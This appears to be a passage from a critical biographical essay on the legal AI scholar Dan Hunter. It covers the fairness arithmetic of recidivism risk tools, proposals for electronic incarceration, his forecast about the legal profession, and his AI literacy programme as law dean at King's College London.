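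The authors attribute people's resistance to "algorithmic aversion", the tendency to prefer a human decision even where a computer has done better. In one experiment, people did not prefer human advice at first, but they stopped relying on the computer after it advised them badly. People excuse a human error as a slip but treat a computer's error as a permanent defect. The authors call this distrust irrational, and some of it is. But they also describe a study in which participants objected to having nobody to negotiate with and to a process that reduced "a human being to a percentage". A more accurate percentage would not resolve these complaints, which are about how an institution treats people.

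### Equal accuracy, unequal mistakes

The most serious objection to risk tools is that they are unfair to Black defendants. Bagaric and colleagues replied that a formula cannot be racist if nobody has put racism into the formula or the data. They knew that seemingly neutral facts can stand in for race. For example, heavy policing of Black neighbourhoods leads to more recorded crime there, and so to more people with criminal records. They proposed finding such proxies and controlling for them.

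Suppose the remedy works completely. A tool that does not use race and was trained on flawless data assesses two groups of 100 people each. In the first group 50 will reoffend, and in the second 20. The tool flags 80 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 80 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
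| Flagged, and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

A person in the first group who will never offend again is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in the second. Nobody has coded a prejudice. The gap follows from the different rates of reoffending:

share wrongly flagged = c × [(1 − p) / p] × [r / (1 − r)]

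Here c is the share of reoffenders the tool catches, p is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and r is the group's rate of reoffending. With c and p both at 0.8, the first two terms come to 0.2. The last term is 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, which gives 20 and 5 per cent.

Closing the gap means giving something else up. To bring the first group down to 5 per cent while keeping flags equally reliable, the tool could catch only 10 of that group's 50 reoffenders instead of 40. Bringing the second group up to 20 per cent while still catching 16 reoffenders would mean also flagging 16 harmless people, so only half the flags in that group would be correct.

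The reply to the charge of bias rests largely on a study of 34,794 federal offenders by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp. The study examined the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a tool that federal probation officers use. Black and white offenders with the same score had the same probability of rearrest. Black offenders tended to score higher, and criminal history accounted for 66 per cent of the difference. Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that criminal history was not a proxy for race.

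This is good evidence against one kind of bias. But the tool in the example passes the same test, since flagged people in both groups have an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, and it still flags people who would not reoffend at four times the rate in one group as in the other. Skeem and Lowenkamp recognised this problem and said that higher average scores might create a disparate impact, which they called a moral question rather than an empirical one. The 2020 articles quote that passage, then return to recommending cleaner data.

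In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) considered groups that offend at different rates and found no easy fix in either restricting a tool's inputs or equalising its outputs. Bagaric and colleagues cite Mayson in a footnote where they describe bias as a design problem of some algorithms, but they do not address the argument. Mayson suggested responding to risk with support. This changes the example, because ten people wrongly offered drug treatment or help finding work lose much less than ten people wrongly kept in jail.

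The same arithmetic applies to judges, however. A judge who caught as many reoffenders and whose suspicions were as reliable would make the same unequal mistakes, but nobody would have a table showing them. The authors are right that a tool's errors can be counted, and this is the strongest point in their favour.

The most useful evidence in either article comes from New York. Researchers at the Center for Court Innovation used data on about 175,000 people arrested in the city in 2015 to build a tool that left out race. Among defendants who were not arrested again, it would have wrongly singled out 22 per cent of Black, 16 per cent of Hispanic and 10 per cent of white people. The researchers then limited the tool so that only people facing charges of violent felony or domestic violence could count as risky enough to detain. The figures became 13, 14 and 13 per cent, and pretrial detention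 fell by 51 per cent. Bagaric and colleagues present this as a success for algorithms, but it is at least as much a success for the limit. The limit is a decision about whom a court should be willing to lock up, and a judge could follow it without a computer.

Later work has moved towards making such choices openly. Verrey, a researcher at the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, designed a "fairness scale" that builds several academic ideas of fairness into models of reoffending, because removing bias first requires a definition of fairness, and every definition is contested. In October 2025 a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, published *Principles for the Use of AI in Criminal Justice*, which calls for deliberate and transparent choices between competing values. The Council's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) turns those principles into steps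 for agencies considering a tool. Both documents offer guidance and don't measure whether today's tools predict better, or more fairly, than the ones Hunter and his co-authors discussed.

### Safeguards

Hunter and colleagues asked for a review of every AI tool courts already use, standards for the data, training for judges, and a statement of likely effects before courts start using any new system. Judges would help write the guidelines. A separate group of experts would advise judges on political uses of AI, since campaigners could run the same software over a judge's past decisions and accuse the judge of being soft on crime.

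Bagaric and colleagues would make sentencing and parole algorithms public, either by having public institutions write the software or by having governments buy all the rights in it. This would prevent a repeat of a Wisconsin case in which a man received a six-year sentence after a judge considered a risk score from a computer program. The program's maker called its workings a trade secret, so the man could not properly challenge the score. Police algorithms would stay secret, because drug dealers who knew that approaching four people in an hour set off an alarm would approach only three. A panel of former judges, lawyers, criminologists and computer scientists would check those algorithms instead.

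These are sensible demands, but publishing a neural network explains less about its decisions than *A Framework* implies. Anyone can read the nine factors in New Jersey's tool. A deep network's weights can be just as public and still give a defendant no reason for the result, as Hunter had told lawyers in 1996. *A Framework* nonetheless quotes the legal technology writer Richard Susskind's remark that AI systems are usually transparent because they can explain their reasoning. That was true of the expert systems that made up most legal AI when Susskind wrote it in 2000. The article also calls for judges to lead the development of AI that can explain itself, which largely concedes that neural networks can't yet do so. Until such systems exist, the simpler tools fit the article's own safeguards better than the neural networks it recommends.

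### Prison without the building

*A Framework* said better prediction would lead to longer prison terms for people likely to reoffend. In the same period, Hunter and Bagaric also proposed closing most prisons.

In *Technological Incarceration and the End of the Prison Crisis*, Bagaric, Hunter and Wolf (2018) proposed confining offenders outside prison. An ankle bracelet would track their location, sensors would let computers watch for forbidden behaviour, and a remotely controlled device could immobilise anyone who tried to escape or commit a crime. Only people guilty of capital offences or their equivalent, and those who tried to escape, would be held in conventional prisons. The United States would spend a fraction of what it now spends on incarceration. Bagaric, Hunter and Svilar (2021) returned to the idea in *Prison Abolition* and estimated that it could cut prison numbers by more than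 90 per cent without making the public less safe.

The two lines of work fit together, since prediction concerns who needs restraint and for how long, and the monitoring proposal concerns where restraint should happen. For many prisoners, living outside under surveillance would surely be better than a cell. But the promise about public safety depends on software recognising a crime before it happens, which is harder than estimating somebody's risk over several years. If a million people were monitored and each triggered one false alarm a year, there would be more than 2,700 false alarms a day, and in some cases a machine would disable a person who had done nothing.

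*From Decarceration to E-carceration* raises a different concern. It asks readers to imagine a person being constantly tracked and recorded, possibly for life, while courts decline to call this punishment because the person agreed to it when there was only one other option. Hunter and his co-authors at least call their scheme incarceration. But its low cost, one of its attractions, is also a danger. Prison costs so much that governments have some reason to limit its use, and they would have less reason to limit a sanction that costs a fraction as much.

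### The death of the legal profession

Hunter also made a forecast about lawyers, arguing in the 2018 paper that technology, globalisation and changing client expectations were undoing the assumptions behind the legal system. Lawyers would compete to provide legal services with technology companies, which would sell programs that generate documents or support legal decisions, and with firms that combine several professions. An article with almost the same title, "The Death of the Legal Profession and the Future of Law", appeared in the *UNSW Law Journal*, volume 43, no 4, in November 2020. Hunter was still giving the talk in 2023, as a keynote at the International Bar Association's *Building the Law Firm of the Future*.

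The title is more drastic than Hunter's prediction. When Josef asked him, soon after his move to QUT, about the next five to ten years, he expected more standardised legal products, software that understood legal texts much better, and a hollowing out of the lower and middle levels of lawyers' work. He also said that lawyers were not going away. On this account, the profession loses its position as the natural home of all legal work.

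Hunter was right about the software. Generative AI can now summarise and draft legal documents in a way no product could in 2020. His prediction about jobs doesn't follow from that alone. When reviewing a contract becomes cheaper, clients may pay for fewer hours or have many more contracts reviewed. Rules about who may give legal advice or appear in court also protect lawyers from some new competitors, however good those competitors' software is. A count of practising lawyers would be a poor test of the forecast, since the total could hold steady while junior work disappeared and any growth in legal work went to other businesses.

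Hunter told students that the field held a world of opportunity, because senior lawyers now looked to younger colleagues for help with technology. But he also expected the lower-level work to vanish, and young lawyers have traditionally learned their trade by doing it. If he was right, law schools or employers would have to find another way to train them, and building a first chatbot in 45 minutes would be only a small part of that training.

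## Leading the law school at King's College London

Hunter's third deanship was at the Dickson Poon School of Law at King's College London. His start date is uncertain. The previous permanent dean, Gillian Douglas, retired, and Alex Türk was to lead the school for 12 months from January 2021, according to King's College London's *Professor Alex Türk appointed Interim Executive Dean* (2020). Hunter was executive dean by 16 January 2024, when he appeared on a university panel about AI. If Türk's term ran as planned, Hunter could have taken over at any time from the start of 2022.

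The school dates from 1831, has almost 2,500 students and is one of nine faculties at King's. Its executive dean manages its budget, teaching and research, and raises money from donors. All the executive deans sit on the University Executive, which sets the university's strategy and oversees how it allocates resources. The terms King's set out for the next dean in 2026 were a permanent professorship and a five-year term as dean, which could be renewed. Hunter's terms may have been different.

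### Teaching lawyers to use AI

At Swinburne, Hunter's students had built legal chatbots by turning rules into code. By 2024, law firms were adopting tools that ran on generative AI, which drafts a contract or summarises a judgment on request. Users need to know how to word a request, a skill known as prompt engineering, and how to check the output, but they don't write rules.

King's profile of Hunter lists the school's first Legal Generative AI Hackathon, held jointly with King's Department of Informatics, between news items from January and March 2024, so it probably took place in early 2024. His role in it is unclear, but he was course director of a three-day workshop and hackathon in October 2024. King's College London's *Legal Generative AI Workshop and Hackathon* describes how participants trained in prompt engineering, looked for practical uses of generative AI in legal work, and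 then developed proofs of concept, rough versions that show whether an idea can work.

The school also helped the international law firm Linklaters develop a GenAI Expert Training programme, though no public source shows what Hunter personally contributed. New Law Journal reported that in 2024 and 2025 he taught the basics of AI to staff at Hugh James, a law firm headquartered in Cardiff.

The largest scheme is the AI Literacy Programme, which Hunter leads. King's College London announced it in November 2025 for a January start (*King's launches world-first AI Literacy Programme for law students and staff*, 2025). Every law student and staff member gets free access to four commercial legal AI tools (Harvey, Legora, Luminance and Lucio AI), a 12-week online course and weekly workshops. The workshops feature law firm partners and company IT executives, according to The Global Legal Post's *King's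 College London university launches 'AI literacy' training*.

Hunter is also the academic lead of the online course. It has three parts of about eight hours each, or roughly two hours a week, with videos, reading, exercises and knowledge checks. King's College London's *AI Literacy for Law* offers a certificate of attendance to those who complete it. That is enough time to learn what the tools do and to practise with them, but the certificate doesn't show that its holder can catch a chatbot's mistake.

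People outside the university can take the course too. In February 2026 the school gave the law firm Hugh James 500 places, as King's College London reported in *Law School opens innovative AI Literacy for Law course* (2026). The firm planned to send five groups of 100 from March, enough for most of its more than 700 staff, including non-lawyers.

King's called the programme a world first. Hunter made a narrower claim in Artificial Lawyer's *Dickson Poon Launches Legal AI Course + AL Interview* (2025). He said other law schools had adopted training that a few technology companies already offered, but none had customised an AI literacy course for all its students or had one run by a dean who was an expert in AI and law. The claim about the dean is probably true, but it describes Hunter more than the course.

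In the same interview, Hunter said that a couple of the companies had approached him, and that he then asked their competitors for free access as well so that the school would not favour one supplier. All of them were immediately interested, unsurprisingly, since students who train on a product may later ask for it at work.

Using several suppliers avoids favouring one, but it does less to offset their shared interest in selling legal AI. They also do more than lend software. Harvey planned to offer workshops and course material, and Luminance's general counsel was due to teach a master's module on AI governance in summer 2026. People who work with these products know things that academics may not, but students still need to hear from somebody with nothing to sell, particularly about when a lawyer should not use the tools. Hunter himself has a commercial interest in the field as a co-founder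 of the generative AI company Graceview, which is not one of the four suppliers.

The hardest test of the programme may come in the King's Legal Clinic, which gives free legal advice to the public. Legora's head of legal engineering said students there would use the company's platform in their clinical work. Unlike a mistake in a classroom exercise, a mistake in the clinic could harm a client who can't afford a second lawyer to check the advice.

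### Research and teaching on the law of AI

The school also offers an online Master of Laws (LLM) in Digital Law, with modules including AI law, financial technology, electronic democracy and data protection. John Zerilli directs the degree, according to King's College London. In the university's *Training Forward*, Zerilli gave several reasons for joining the school and said that Hunter's enthusiasm was "the final push".

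Hunter's part in the school's other ventures is harder to establish. An alumnus in the United States funded the Jeff Price Chair in Digital Law with the largest gift King's had received from that country. Raising such money is part of a dean's job, but there is no public account of Hunter securing this gift.

The Centre for Data Futures, a research centre in the school, studies how people can help shape tools that rely on data at every stage of the tools' life. King's College London announced that the centre had won a grant from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation to set up a Data Empowerment Clinic and research large language models. Hunter has no documented role in running the centre.

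King's is also part of a project to let people without technical training audit AI systems for errors and harm. King's described the project as the first of its kind and said it was for regulators and end users. Involving users makes sense. An engineer can test whether a benefits program runs as designed, but a claimant may be quicker to notice that the design ignores people whose income changes every week. In 2020 Hunter and his co-authors wanted a panel of specialists to check secret algorithms used by police, and auditing by ordinary users would open that work to many more people.

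However, there is no evidence that Hunter works on the audit project. His King's profile lists the announcement under news, but it also lists the gift of a bronze lion to the university's alumni association in Hong Kong, so the listing is weak evidence of anything beyond his being dean.

Another King's project, on AI in the justice system, starts from the position that there is not enough data to know whether AI can help. Hunter and his co-authors were less cautious in 2020, when they urged courts to use AI to predict reoffending and suggest sentences. Any connection between Hunter and this King's project is also undocumented.

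### Hunter on generative AI

Hunter had already taught law students about AI in the early 1990s, at Melbourne University and at Chicago-Kent College of Law, according to *Up in the AI*, a podcast by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys on which he was a guest. When King's announced the literacy programme, he called AI "no longer optional for the next generation of lawyers". He had also discussed the school's response to AI in "The AI Era of Law", a King's feature published in May 2025.

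In a recorded talk for King's staff, online by May 2024, Hunter described AI as a complement to lawyers that could take over the mundane parts of their work, according to the university's summary. He encouraged colleagues to try the tools, expecting familiarity to reduce their fears, and suggested that lawyers who resisted AI might find their ways of working obsolete. He also accepted that students still had to develop essential skills.

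One of his warnings was about lawyers who had relied on precedents that AI had made up. A large language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Case citations have a regular form, usually two names, a year and a page number, so a model can produce one that looks right when no such case exists. In 1996 Hunter had told lawyers that neural networks were no use to an advocate who needed arguments and authorities. Large language models are neural networks that can produce many of both, but some of the authorities don't exist. IKBALS, his project of the early 1990s, avoided this problem because it could only point lawyers to cases it had stored.

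The remedy is to look up and read every case, which uses up some of the time the tool saved. It also requires the skills that Hunter wanted students to keep. Someone who has never learned to read a judgment closely can confirm that a case exists, but may not notice that the chatbot has misstated what the court decided.

Hunter told Artificial Lawyer that the school's two biggest challenges were academic integrity and preparing students for jobs. He thought it had managed the first "fairly well", though he gave no figures. In his own AI classes, he requires students to write their work with large language models and submit a report on how they used them, so he can see whether they prompted well. This is sensible because a polished essay no longer shows that a student understood the subject. A student could also have a chatbot write the report, so it would be worth asking for the original prompts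 or discussing the work with the student.

The school was developing AI tutors for students but did not use generative AI to mark papers. Hunter gave no reason for this policy, which contrasts with his work on sentencing, where he wanted software to make judges more consistent. Examiners also disagree about similar essays, but a chatbot might not help because it may give the same essay two different marks.

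Hunter said that students were generally optimistic about the technology but uncertain about their own job prospects. He answered them with the old joke about people running from a bear, saying that they don't have to be faster than the bear, "they just have to run faster than UCL grads". He also named graduates of the London School of Economics, Oxford and Cambridge.

This is reasonable careers advice, because employers do compare candidates. But it works only while other universities are slower, and the companies that gave King's free access have good reason to offer it to UCL too. Being ahead of other graduates also may not be enough. In 2020 Hunter had expected technology to hollow out the lower levels of legal work, and if that happens there will be fewer junior jobs for graduates of every law school. Better training can help King's students compete for those jobs but can't do much to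 increase their number.

### Regulation and advanced AI

Hunter's views on regulating AI are much less clear. In January 2024 he joined a panel on AI development, regulation and policy, which King's reported under a headline about "moving beyond the panic". That phrase came from Joanna Zylinska, of the university's digital humanities department, who compared fears about machine learning with the nineteenth-century belief that photography would kill painting. James Snook, a director at the advisory firm Flint Global, asked when and how far policymakers should intervene. King's College London's *King's academics and industry experts discuss developing AI* (2024) quoted both of them but not Hunter, so the headline is not evidence of his opinion.

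His 2020 proposals on reviewing and publishing algorithms were about criminal justice. Since joining King's, he has made no known statement on how governments should regulate AI in general. There is also no known statement from him on the risks of advanced AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems. His enthusiasm for legal AI tools doesn't reveal his views on either subject, since someone can want every law student to use a chatbot and still favour strict rules for the companies that build them.

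### The deanship in 2026

King's advertised Hunter's post on 29 May 2026, with applications closing on 26 June and final interviews in late August or early September. King's College London's *Executive Dean of The Dickson Poon School of Law* (2026) gave no reason for the vacancy. King's College London's *King's Leadership Team* (2026), a chart dated June, still listed Hunter as executive dean. On 10 September the university advertised for a vice dean to support "the Executive Dean", but King's College London's *Professor of Law and Vice Dean Education* (2026) did not name the executive dean.

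As of early December 2026, there is no known announcement of a successor or of Hunter's plans, so June is the last month for which his tenure is firmly documented. The interview dates do not show that he has left, because universities often appoint new deans months before they start.

In its job description for the next dean, King's listed the Digital Law degree, the AI Literacy Programme, the hackathons and the work with law firms among the school's recent achievements, but it did not mention AI in the essential requirements. These include a doctorate or equivalent experience in law or a related subject, a record of research leadership and the ability to manage complex budgets.

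The Digital Law degree should continue under such a dean, since Zerilli directs it and the school has a department covering private, intellectual property and digital law. The literacy course is more at risk, because Hunter is its academic lead and promoted it partly on his own expertise. If he gives up that role too, King's will need somebody else to keep the course current with tools that change every few months.
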